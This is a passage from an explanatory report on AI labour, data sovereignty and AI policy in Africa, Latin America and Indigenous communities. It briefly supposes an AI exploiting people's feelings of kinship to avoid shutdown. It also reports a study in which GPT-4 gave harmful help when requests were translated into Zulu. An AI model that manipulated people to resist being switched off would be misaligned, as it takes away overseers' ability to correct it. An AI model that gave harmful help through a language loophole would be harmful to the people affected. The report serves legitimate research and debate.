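Some of this work makes AI safer for other people. *Time* reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers at Sama had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid such text. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama said the fee also had to cover its other costs.

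The psychological evidence comes mainly from moderators who are suing Meta. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, diagnosed more than 140 of them with conditions including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), anxiety and depression. Odongo reports that 81% of those Kanyanya evaluated had severe or extremely severe PTSD, with symptoms that lasted at least a year after they left the job. Kanyanya concluded that the work was the main cause. Managers first expected the moderators to deal with each item in 70 seconds, and later in 50.

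The moderators who joined the lawsuit are probably worse affected than those who didn't. But Meta's Nairobi moderation centre had only a little over 200 positions when it closed in 2023, so 140 diagnoses would be a lot even if every moderator outside the lawsuit were healthy. The exact share of moderators affected is unknown because of staff turnover.

Surveys of data workers have a similar weakness, because researchers often reach these workers through labour groups, whose members are likely to have more complaints than other workers. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) describes a survey of 134 Kenyans recruited through a workers' collective, and WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) was a joint project with the Data Labelers Association. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) reports that, of 63 workers who answered a question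 about their difficulties, 88.9% mentioned low pay, 85.7% high emotional stress and 82.5% a fear of reprisals if they spoke up. Workers who fear reprisals may also avoid surveys altogether, which would lead surveys to understate complaints.

Software also manages much of this work. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators*, companies typically judge staff on measures such as speed, error rates and idle time. Workers can be "on the bench", meaning they must stay on call without pay.

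Kenya's Data Labelers Association gained 339 members in its first week (Computer Weekly, *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*) and had about 800 by October 2025 (AFP, 2025). Its vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, told AFP that he had spent whole days outlining wounds in photographs of dead bodies, with no mental health support. The association wants fair pay and better conditions, not an end to data work. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Joan Kinyua, a labeller and organiser, says that Kenyans call good things "cake" and that she is the cake. She thinks governments in the Global South are giving away educated labour without fighting for workers' rights. She objects to the terms on which Kenya takes part in the AI industry, but assumes that taking part is worthwhile.

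### The cases against Meta

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleges that misleading job advertisements hid the nature of the work and that bringing people to Kenya this way amounted to human trafficking. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, had defended its wages by arguing that paying much more would "distort local labor markets".

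In January 2023 Meta decided to close the moderation centre. That March, 183 moderators sued over their dismissal and alleged that Meta had told Majorel, the new contractor, not to hire them. According to Nothias, a researcher at New York University, Meta argued in each case that Kenyan courts could not try it because it was not based in Kenya. It also said that it did not employ the moderators. A labour judge provisionally called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used its software. Mediation failed, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could stand trial in Kenya, DW reported.

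The moderators' case, which now has 187 petitioners, is proceeding together with Motaung's. On 22 April 2026 the labour court summoned a Meta official for cross-examination about an affidavit. The moderators say she misleadingly denied in it that Meta had taken part in hiring or dismissing them. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) describes the ruling as clearing the way for a full hearing. After more than four years, no court has decided whether the main allegations are true. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny them and say that professionals were available to look after moderators' mental health.

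In a newer dispute over labelling, Sama workers told Swedish newspapers in February 2026 that they had been reviewing footage from Meta's smart glasses that showed people undressing, having sex and using the toilet. Less than two months later, Meta ended the contract, and Sama gave 1,108 people six days' notice of redundancy. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that Meta blamed Sama's standards, while Sama said it had never heard of any failure. According to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), Sama tried to keep the work. Naftali Wambalo, a workers' organiser, accused Meta of retaliating against those who had spoken out.

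Thirty former workers were suing by August over the material they had to label and the confidentiality agreements they had to sign. Muthoni reports that they want 100 million shillings each (about $775,000).

Another case is about Facebook's algorithms. In November 2021, during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. His son and others argue that Meta's algorithms spread such posts. The case was due back in Kenya's High Court on 12 November 2026 (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). The petitioners want Meta to employ enough moderators who know the languages and cultures involved. This would protect more Ethiopians from incitement, but it would also require moderators to read those posts.

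West Africa Weekly's *Kenyan court rules that Facebook is subject to local labour laws* connects Meta's claim to be outside Kenyan jurisdiction with "digital colonialism". Kenyan judges have repeatedly rejected that claim, so the label fits Meta's argument better than the outcome.

Kenya's government has its own dealings with technology companies, so this is not simply a case of a foreign company against a powerless country. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took its legal troubles to the president. It also counts at least 12 publicly documented dealings between the state and large technology companies since 2023, many with terms that remain hidden from the public. Gathimba argues that the government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has effectively taken Meta's side. According to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content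 Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026), the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan rights organisation, wants the government to regulate the outsourcing industry more tightly and investigate the companies.

### Jobs and harm from the same company

Sama, which has been accused of exploitation, has also been studied in a randomised trial. Between 2017 and 2020, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, followed 1,115 young people from poor areas who had applied for Sama's free training. They randomly assigned 548 applicants to receive training and a referral for a job at Sama, 286 to receive training alone, and 281 to receive neither.

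About two and a half years later, people with training and a referral earned 37% more than the comparison group, which averaged 13,440 shillings a month. Their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. The gain in earnings was 60% for women and 26% for men, and they were also more satisfied with their lives, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*. Training alone did not raise earnings, so the benefit came from the jobs. Only about half of those referred ever worked at Sama's Nairobi centre, which suggests that those who did gained considerably more than 37%.

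Average pay was $301 a month including benefits, about 2.5 times the formal minimum wage, which Atkin and colleagues call generous. Workers typically did 22 nine-hour shifts a month, so they earned about $1.50 an hour. *Labeling the unbearable*, a report on Nairobi data workers in 2026 by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, gives almost the same rate, HK$12 an hour, as evidence of exploitation. Atkin and colleagues compare the pay with other jobs in Nairobi, while The Standard compares it with the wealth of Silicon Valley.

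The trial's participants tagged and sorted images, and its surveys covered money and happiness but not trauma, so it does not show that moderation was good for moderators. But the difference between safe labelling and harmful moderation depends on what workers see, as those who labelled footage from smart glasses discovered.

Access to AI jobs and protection from exploitation therefore do not have to conflict. Sama could have warned applicants what they would see, given workers more time for each item and let them speak freely to a therapist without eliminating the jobs. An honest warning would also strengthen the argument that workers choose these jobs, since people cannot freely choose a job whose nature the employer hides. Fairwork (2025), a research project that has assessed Sama at the company's invitation, sets minimum standards for AI supply chains that clients could write into contracts.

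Protecting workers can conflict with keeping jobs when the client can move the work elsewhere. Meta has twice ended work with Sama in Nairobi, and in April 2025 *The Guardian* reported that moderators for Meta in Ghana were also describing depression and anxiety. A Kenyan minister may worry that strict rules will send the next contract to Accra. Common standards across African countries would reduce that worry, though a company could still move the work to another continent or give it to an AI model.

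### African governments and the fear of missing out

African governments' plans focus on getting more AI. In July 2024, the African Union's member states endorsed a continental AI strategy for 2025 to 2030. It presents AI as a way to improve farming, health care and education, and also discusses bias, disinformation, job losses and threats to African cultures. In April 2025, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, issued the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which proposed a $60 billion AI fund from public, private and charitable sources. The declaration set the amount as an aspiration and obliged nobody to contribute.

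Africa is severely short of computing power. It has nearly a fifth of the world's people but only around 1% of its data-centre capacity. In 2025 Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced plans to install about 12,000 advanced Nvidia chips in five African countries over several years. Elon Musk's xAI already had about 200,000 chips at a single site in Memphis. The planned chips would help universities and start-ups run and adapt models, but they would not be enough to build a frontier model.

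Africans also speak about 2,000 languages, most of which appear rarely in training data. As in Southeast Asia, this can make a model less safe. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into several languages and gave them to GPT-4. It provided harmful help about 53% of the time in Zulu, compared with less than 1% in English. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about today's models. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, has been building datasets and translation tools for African languages since 2019.

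Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* connects this work to data sovereignty. The Cape Town think tank wants broadcasters and community archives to control the exchange of the local-language material that developers need. It fears that investment will otherwise benefit only "extractive frontier models". Under its proposal, a radio station in Malawi could set terms for the use of its Chichewa recordings instead of having to either give them away or withhold them.

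Some African scholars base their arguments about AI on ubuntu, a southern African ethical idea often summarised as "a person is a person through other persons". In a 2020 paper for Harvard's Carr Center, the Zimbabwean-born computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi argued that much of the thinking behind AI treats people as separate, rational individuals. He argued that if people need relationships to be fully human, a system that isolates them or widens inequality harms them even if each user has agreed to its terms. This argument applies to the Kenyan moderators, whose confidentiality agreements stopped them from telling their families why they were unwell.

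Ubuntu nonetheless does not explain well what Africans as a whole think about AI. It comes from one part of the continent, and politicians can cite community values to silence dissenters. The Kenyan moderators' lawyers rely on labour law and constitutional rights that a European lawyer would recognise. Opinion also varies between countries. Nigerians were unusually hopeful in one of the surveys described earlier, while young South Africans were unusually alarmed in another.

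### Why some African researchers study catastrophic risk

A small number of African researchers work on the dangers of extremely capable AI. The Kenyan lawyer Cecil Abungu founded the ILINA Program in Nairobi, which trains researchers in this field, and AI Safety South Africa runs courses in Cape Town. Kenya was the only African country among the founders of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024.

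Africans, like Indians, have a reason to care about frontier AI because it could endanger countries that do not build it. A virus made with AI would reach African countries with few intensive care beds and little capacity to produce vaccines. An attack on M-Pesa, a mobile payment system used for much of everyday spending in Kenya, would hurt many people who have no other account.

It is less clear whether African countries can influence how others build frontier AI. In a 2023 paper, Abungu and colleagues disputed the assumption that only the United States, China and Europe matter in governing catastrophic AI risk. They argued that countries in the Global South and their coalitions could be fairly consequential, but their leading examples were India and Singapore. A single African country has less to bargain with than either. The African Union's 55 members could offer more as a bloc, particularly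 if companies want access to their data, workers and future customers.

Research ICT Africa complains that global safety discussions often concentrate on frontier risks and ignore targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. It wants developers to remain accountable for a system from its design until well after its release. Researchers who fear loss of control want much the same monitoring, so the two groups compete for attention and money more than they disagree about what companies should do.

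Kenyan media covered the alarm over advanced AI in late 2026. Three days before publishing Ngugi's article on moderators, the technology site Techweez reported that four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI to freeze the development of advanced AI. The coverage shows that the subject reached Kenyan readers, but not whether it frightened them. People who had just lost their jobs at Sama might reasonably have thought more about the harm the companies had already done.

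### The Santiago declaration and Latam-GPT

In October 2023, a week before Britain's summit on frontier AI, about 20 Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted the Santiago declaration in Chile. They called for closer cooperation with one another and for ethical AI that took account of the region's cultures, languages and social inequalities. The declaration is not binding, but it set out a regional position before most of these countries had any law on AI.

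Inequality makes errors and surveillance more threatening. In 2019 a Brazilian network of security researchers found that 90.5% of the people arrested through facial recognition in the cases it could document were Black, while a little over half of Brazilians identify as Black or mixed-race. Police already arrested Black Brazilians disproportionately, so the figure does not prove that the software was at fault, but it suggests that the technology could reinforce an old injustice. For this reason, Brazilian campaigners often demand a ban and not just a more accurate system.

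Latin America also has data workers, who can be worse off than office employees. Karen Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022 that about 200,000 Venezuelans had joined two labelling platforms by mid-2018, when hyperinflation was destroying local wages, and made up as much as 75% of the platforms' workforces. Venezuelans could earn dollars from home, a real benefit in a collapsing economy, but the collapse also let platforms find people willing to work for very little. AFP describes the movement for better pay and conditions as stretching from Kenya to Colombia.

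The region's best-known attempt to become less dependent is Latam-GPT, an open language model led by CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, with partners in many other countries. CENIA released it in February 2026. The developers gathered more than eight terabytes of text from libraries, universities and other institutions to improve the model's coverage of the region's history, law and ways of speaking. They began with Spanish and Portuguese and planned to add Indigenous languages.

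Latam-GPT's initial budget was about $550,000, far less than the cost of training a frontier model. CENIA could afford the project partly because it adapted Meta's Llama model and trained the first version on Amazon's cloud. Latin Americans therefore control the added data and the finished model, but not the computing power or the original design. The developers said they did not intend to compete with ChatGPT. It would be more useful to test whether a court in Peru or a school in Paraguay finds that Latam-GPT makes fewer mistakes about local matters than a much more capable foreign model.

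### Water and electricity in Chile and Uruguay

In 2019 Google proposed a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. Chile was nearly a decade into a severe drought, and the plans would have let Google draw up to 169 litres of groundwater a second. At 170 litres per person per day, that would supply about 86,000 people, roughly the population of Cerrillos. Local activists found the figure in Google's environmental documents, and residents narrowly rejected the project in a non-binding municipal consultation.

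In February 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly reversed the permit because the authorities had not properly considered the effect of climate change on the aquifer. In September Google said it would restart the application with air cooling, which needs far less water.

Uruguay had a similar dispute in 2023, during a drought that left Montevideo so short of fresh water that the public utility mixed in salty water from the River Plate estuary. Google was planning a data centre nearby that would have used 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, as much as 55,000 people use at home. The public learned this only after Daniel Pena, a researcher at the University of the Republic, took the environment ministry to court for the information. Google later chose a smaller design with air cooling and began construction in 2024.

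Both campaigns got Google to change its design without keeping data centres out of the country, which is good evidence against treating such disputes as a choice between technology and nature. But air cooling usually needs more electricity, so it moves some of the strain from the aquifer to the power grid. Data centres also employ few people once they are built, and the foreign companies that use them can serve customers anywhere. Residents of Cerrillos could therefore have borne the local burden of a service that mostly benefited other people.

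Chile's government still wants the data centre industry. In a national plan published in December 2024, it said it expected 28 more data centres and about $2.5 billion of investment within a few years.

### Brazil and Argentina

In December 2024 Brazil's Senate passed a bill to regulate AI according to risk. It would ban some uses, such as social scoring, and give people a right to an explanation and human review when AI makes important decisions about them. Developers would have to pay copyright owners for works used in training, which goes further than the European law that inspired much of the bill. Senators weakened it before the vote by removing social media algorithms from the high-risk list. The bill then went to the lower house, which was still debating it a year later.

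For Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, sovereignty over AI meant both restraining foreign companies and developing the technology at home. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority stopped Meta from using Brazilians' posts to train AI. It lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users more clearly how it was using their posts and how they could object. Later that year Lula's government was promoting a plan to spend 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) on AI by 2028, including a supercomputer and models trained in Portuguese.

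President Javier Milei has offered Argentina as a place where AI companies can escape such rules. His government promises large investors tax breaks and stable conditions for 30 years. In October 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data centre project in Argentina that could cost up to $25 billion and use 500 megawatts of power, though the letter does not commit them to build it. Milei believes Argentina can gain by supplying foreign developers with land, energy and light regulation, an arrangement that critics of data colonialism would regard as the problem.

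In July 2024 Argentina's security ministry, under President Javier Milei, created a unit to use machine learning to analyse past crimes and predict future ones. Amnesty International warned that this could threaten human rights.

Brazil and Argentina are both middle-income countries with large Catholic populations and a history of Iberian colonial rule, and neither makes frontier models. Broad cultural differences therefore do not readily explain why they chose such different policies. Politics seems a more likely explanation, since in June 2023, six months before Milei took office, Argentina's previous government issued recommendations for trustworthy AI that emphasised ethics and human responsibility.

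Economic need also matters, because Argentina has been chronically short of dollars and so has more reason to accept an investor's terms. Brazil was also competing for the same investment. Lula's government announced tax breaks for data centres in September 2025, while Congress was considering the rules.

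## Indigenous peoples' positions on AI and data

The Chilean-led Latam-GPT team plans to add Indigenous languages to its model. Many Indigenous organisations would first ask who had agreed to the plan. They claim a right, known as Indigenous data sovereignty, to govern data about their members, lands, languages and knowledge, and assert it against governments and universities as well as foreign companies.

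### OCAP and CARE

The First Nations are the Indigenous peoples of Canada other than the Inuit and Métis. In 1998 a committee that ran a health survey of First Nations and Inuit communities proposed three principles for handling data about these communities: ownership, control and access. It soon added possession, forming the acronym OCAP. According to the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, communities had complained that outsiders studied them constantly, rarely returned the results and brought them little benefit.

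According to the Arctic data project ELOKA, Indigenous data specialists drafted a more general set of principles, called CARE, at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018. The table applies both sets to an imaginary nation whose elders have recorded traditional stories.

| Principle | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership (OCAP) | The community owns information about itself collectively | One storyteller cannot sell the whole collection |
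| Control (OCAP) | The community can govern every stage of a project | Its council approves a speech model before training starts |
| Access (OCAP) | The community can obtain its information wherever it is | A museum lets the nation copy its old tapes |
| Possession (OCAP) | The community physically holds the data | The recordings are on the nation's own server |
| Collective benefit (CARE) | Indigenous peoples gain from the data | The nation gets a free transcription tool |
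| Authority to control (CARE) | Others respect Indigenous peoples' right to govern the data | A company asks the council as well as the speakers |
| Responsibility (CARE) | Users of the data show how their work supports the people | The company reports what it built |
| Ethics (CARE) | Indigenous rights and wellbeing come first throughout | The company removes a sacred story, even if accuracy suffers |

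The OCAP and CARE principles overlap, but the First Nations Information Governance Centre insists that OCAP is specific to First Nations. It registered the name as a trademark after researchers misrepresented the principles. CARE is for anyone who works with Indigenous data.

### What individual consent and open data leave out

In the 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University took blood from members of the Havasupai tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon, to study diabetes. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and return the samples. The First Nations Information Governance Centre cites the case as one of the reasons First Nations needed OCAP.

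Better consent forms would have solved only part of the problem. Even if every donor had agreed to the migration research, it would still have made claims about the ancestors of Havasupai people who gave no blood, and contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. Similarly, a fluent speaker can agree to record her voice, but a model trained on the recording also learns words and idioms she shares with the rest of her community.

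Most research says something about people who never agreed to it. A study of smokers, for example, affects smokers who did not take part, but hardly anyone thinks smokers should have a collective veto. The best argument for treating a First Nation differently is that it is a political community with its own government. The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples also recognises their right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, although it is not a binding treaty.

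Open data can also conflict with Indigenous rights. Many scientists follow the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. *CARE Principles*, a guide from the Australian research data organisation ARDC, explains that the Global Indigenous Data Alliance wrote CARE because FAIR did not address Indigenous rights. A map of burial sites, for example, could meet every FAIR principle and help looters find the sites. CARE does not forbid sharing data, but *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2020) acknowledges a tension between protecting Indigenous rights and supporting open data and machine learning.

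### How Te Hiku Media built its speech recognition

Te Hiku Media, a radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five Māori tribes, or *iwi*. Its staff wanted to help revive the Māori language. In 1913, 90% of Māori schoolchildren were native speakers, but by 1985 only 12% of Māori spoke the language, according to the newsletter Numlock News. The station had thousands of hours of recordings, many of native-speaking elders, but transcribing them by hand was slow.

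Te Hiku staff first explained the project to elders and invited them to read phrases aloud at the station. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes the public campaign that followed, which aimed to reach children, learners and other adults. In 10 days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech with matching text. MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) reports that Te Hiku promised to act as a guardian and told contributors, "you still own your audio".

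That promise is the basis of the station's Kaitiakitanga License, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Te Hiku Media (2022) explains in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* that Māori custom governs the use of the data and any tools made from it, and that benefits should return to the people the data came from. The station does not release its Māori data openly, so anyone who wants to use it has to ask. Under the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers Te Hiku Media's online speech tools, people who submit recordings remain the guardians of those recordings.

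Te Hiku gives an economic reason for refusing to open its data. Most Indigenous people lack the computers and specialists they would need to profit from open data, so the gains would go mainly to companies that have both. Te Hiku itself used open-source software from the Mozilla Foundation to build its first model. But unlike Mozilla, which released its own code, Te Hiku would be giving away recordings of other people's voices.

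*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the recogniser's word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words, fell from 27% to 10% as the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. NVIDIA, whose software Te Hiku uses, reports 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. Te Hiku designed its own test for Māori, so the Māori score is not directly comparable with the scores of other companies' models on other recordings.

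Local control affected which errors the team would tolerate. In the far north, many native speakers pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (listen) sounds like *hakarongo*, but the spelling stays the same. A new version of the model had a lower error rate but sometimes wrote *whakamua* (forward) as *haka mua*, which is gibberish. The language specialists held it back because the station answers to the five tribes whose dialect the model was getting wrong. A company that looked only at the average error rate would probably have released it. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had caused the problem, so they added about 90 hours of regionally varied Māori and more than 500 hours of artificially combined Māori and English. This fixed the spelling and lowered the error rate further.

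### The objection to Whisper

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that this included 1,381 hours of Māori. The true amount may be lower, because OpenAI sorted the audio by language automatically, and it acknowledges in its Whisper paper that most of one collection labelled Welsh was in English.

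Four members of Te Hiku's team responded with an essay, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Willison (2023) quotes their main questions: where OpenAI got Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build a model from the data and release it. According to Best of AI's summary of the essay, they adapted Whisper with Te Hiku's own data and it performed much better, but they said they would not use such a model in their services.

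"Data is like our land and natural resources," the Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru said in the New Straits Times' *AI sparks concern about data sovereignty* (2023). The comparison, which is close to the idea of data colonialism, is imperfect because copying a recording does not take it away from anyone. But Māori can still lose income and influence if a foreign company sells them tools made from their speech, and the company's mistakes may also affect them. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Scoop (2024) that OpenAI and Google would not have released tools with such bad pronunciation if proficient speakers had been involved.

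### AI as a possible relation

Some Indigenous scholars and artists have asked what people might owe to AI itself. *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) replies to a manifesto by Joi Ito that made human flourishing the goal of technology. It proposes that people extend their circle of relationships to machines and treat them with respect and reciprocity, not as tools or slaves. Three of its four authors each draw on a different tradition.

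- Noelani Arista suggests treating AI as *ʻĀIna*, a pun on the Hawaiian word for land. She objects that people now imagine AI as a slave that increases its developers' wealth and *mana* (power or prestige).
- Archer Pechawis starts from the Plains Cree language, which divides things into animate and inanimate. A record player is animate and a record is not, but both have a place in the circle of kinship.
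- Suzanne Kite turns to Lakota thought, in which stones can be ancestors that know and speak. Computers contain minerals, so a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the mines they came from.

Lewis and colleagues stress that there is no single Indigenous philosophy and that they do not speak for their communities. Pechawis reports that when he suggested at a dinner party in 2018 that AI be accepted as kin, most of his friends, who came from several Native nations, opposed the idea, some vehemently. One later wrote that AI was already an exploitative, capitalist technology. Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, said he would accept an AI as a relative on certain conditions, but expected many Cree people to refuse.

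Pechawis fears very intelligent systems that obey governments and corporations and repeat the values behind the genocide of Indigenous peoples. He is not worried about rogue AI destroying humanity. Researchers worried about loss of control could reply that a dangerous system might exploit people's feelings of kinship to avoid being switched off. The essay does not address this objection, and it concedes that turning its ideas into software specifications will take a long time.

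The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (Lewis, 2020) came out of two workshops in 2019. More than 30 people from New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific took part, according to the University of Hawaiʻi. Two of the paper's authors were from Te Hiku. The paper uses "protocol" to mean guidelines for beginning and maintaining relationships with people or other beings. Under its guidelines, developers should start with the needs of a particular community, respect that community's data sovereignty and consider the whole life of the hardware, from mining to disposal.

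P2P Foundation's *Guidelines for Indigenous-Centred AI Design* defines "ethical" as aligning with Indigenous perspectives. That leaves a developer unsure what to do when those perspectives conflict. Working with one community at a time makes such conflicts easier to handle, but it offers little guidance for a model with users in every country.

### Recent statements at the United Nations

Indigenous representatives have brought these concerns to the UN. In 2025 its Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues called for Indigenous peoples to have a meaningful part in developing and governing AI. At the Forum's 2026 session, Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, who belongs to the Mbororo, a herding people in Chad, presented a study of AI's benefits and dangers. Mongabay's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous stewardship, say U.N. experts* (2026) reports that AI can help communities detect fires, deforestation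 and illegal extraction. But data centres and their energy sources can lead to land-grabbing, mining and the exploitation of water.

In July 2026 the UN's Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples held a panel on AI. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact (2026), a federation based in Thailand, asked it for guidance that respects self-determination and data sovereignty, and warned against "another tool of digital colonization". The request is harder to satisfy in Asia than in New Zealand or Canada, because several Asian governments, including China's, deny that the term "Indigenous peoples" applies to groups in their countries and so are unlikely to recognise those groups' data rights.

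That September, UNESCO, Microsoft and the research group GovLab held a meeting in New York on "data commons", through which communities would set the terms for using their languages. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports that participants wanted Indigenous peoples to make decisions from the earliest stages of design. Microsoft has an interest in obtaining language data, but a company that negotiates for it at least accepts that it needs permission.

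Some Indigenous leaders emphasize the benefits more. According to The New Real Magazine, Chief Nixiwaka Yawanawá in Brazil welcomed a partnership with Refik Anadol, an artist who uses AI, and said it strengthened his people's culture and their ability to defend their forest. The Yawanawá had agreed to this project, so his enthusiasm is compatible with objecting to companies taking data without asking.

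First Nations, Māori and Mbororo representatives come from very different traditions but make similar claims about data. Their peoples' shared history of losing land and authority to outsiders explains this better than a shared view of nature does. The representatives have also met at workshops and UN sessions for years, so they did not all arrive at these claims independently.

### Who speaks for a people?

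When a right belongs to a group, someone has to exercise it on the group's behalf. OCAP leaves this to each First Nation, many of which have their own privacy laws and research review committees. But a council could use the same powers to block a study of its own corruption, or of violence against women in the community. OCAP also does not settle what should happen when a member wants to share something the council wants to keep private.

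The Māori language has no single owner who could sign a contract. Te Hiku answers to five northern tribes, 84% of whose members live outside the region, and its recordings include speakers from other parts of the country. A project limited to one dialect is easier to govern. At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng have made an artificial voice that speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026), an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that Keegan will not release the model publicly and is discussing its guardianship with the three tribes of the woman whose voice it copies. Keegan told 1News in *'What is real?'* (2025) that other tribes could make their own voices.

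### Rules for data that companies have already scraped

A licence works only if people accept it or a court enforces it. Te Hiku can refuse someone access to its archive, but it cannot easily stop a company in California from collecting Māori videos from YouTube. Copyright may protect a recording but not a language. Kukutai (2024) notes that New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as a *taonga*, or treasure, of the Māori people, but that law has little force abroad.

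Removing data later is even harder. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed retraining Whisper without Māori. A reply pointed out that the request was on the page for an English-only version. Even if OpenAI retrained the multilingual versions, it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

Possession is the most practical of the OCAP principles. In 2026 Māori launched a storage network, Te Pā Tūwatawata, so that tribes could hold their own data. Mikaere, one of its advocates, told RNZ (2026) that others had extracted Māori data as they had land and language. The network can protect recordings that are not yet public, but not those already in training sets. For those, governments could require developers to disclose their sources, or could refuse to buy models from developers who will not. One New Zealand government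 lab already uses Te Hiku's licence by default for cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*.

### Does refusal leave a language without tools?

Te Hiku's success shows that a people can reject an outside model and still have speech recognition. But Māori is an official language with an unusually large archive, and the government gave the station's language platform NZ$13 million in 2019. Few Indigenous languages have 5,000 hours of usable audio or comparable funding. Te Hiku is developing the platform partly so that smaller communities can build their own tools, which would make it easier for them to refuse outside models.

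Withholding data can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* acknowledges that fear of exploitation sometimes leads people to withhold knowledge even from members of their own community, who then cannot pass it on.

Refusal does not keep outside models away either. IEEE Spectrum reports that ChatGPT already writes fluent standard Māori, and learners may well use it whatever their tribes think of OpenAI. Māori developers can still offer dialects, better pronunciation and a say in how the tools work. Transcription accuracy does not measure whether either kind of tool leads people to speak more Māori at home, so researchers would need to follow learners over several years to find out. Māori developers also need steady funding. The Waikato voice runs on computing power that a Wellington company donated for one year.

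## Tests of whose values AI models express

Te Hiku Media's main complaint is about who controls a language. Many people outside the West also worry that AI models, which learn largely from Western text, may spread Western values to their users. Putin has made this argument about Russia. Singapore's digital minister has said that models trained mainly on English may not suit Southeast Asia, according to Colville, Yang and colleagues in *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report.

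Researchers test this worry by measuring cultural alignment, or how closely a model's answers match the values reported by people of a given country or group. Most tests show that models, including Chinese ones, lean towards Western values. The tests are much less reliable at pinpointing a particular model's values.

### Measuring the distance between a model and a country

The main method uses ten questions from the World Values Survey, whose answers determine a country's place on the Inglehart–Welzel map described earlier. The questions cover, for example, how important God is to people, whether abortion can be justified and how proud people are of their nationality. Researchers put the same questions to a model and convert its answers into coordinates in the same way. The horizontal coordinate, x, is higher for self-expression, and the vertical one, y, for secular values. The distance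 between a model (m) and a country (c) is then

d = √((x_m − x_c)² + (y_m − y_c)²)

In an invented example, a model is at (2.0, 0.5) on the map, Country A is at (1.7, 0.9) and Country B is at (−1.0, −3.5). The model's distance from A is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and its distance from B is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so its answers are much closer to those of people in A. But the map reduces ten answers to two numbers, so the model's answer about abortion could still differ from that of most people in A.

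Tao, Viberg and colleagues applied this method to OpenAI's models in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), and by 2024 they had tested five, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They asked each model to answer as "an average human being" and compared its answers with those from 107 countries and territories. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's distance from Finland was 0.20, and its distance from Jordan was 4.10.

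Telling the models to answer as an average person from each country reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan to 0.36. However, its distance from Finland rose to 2.43.

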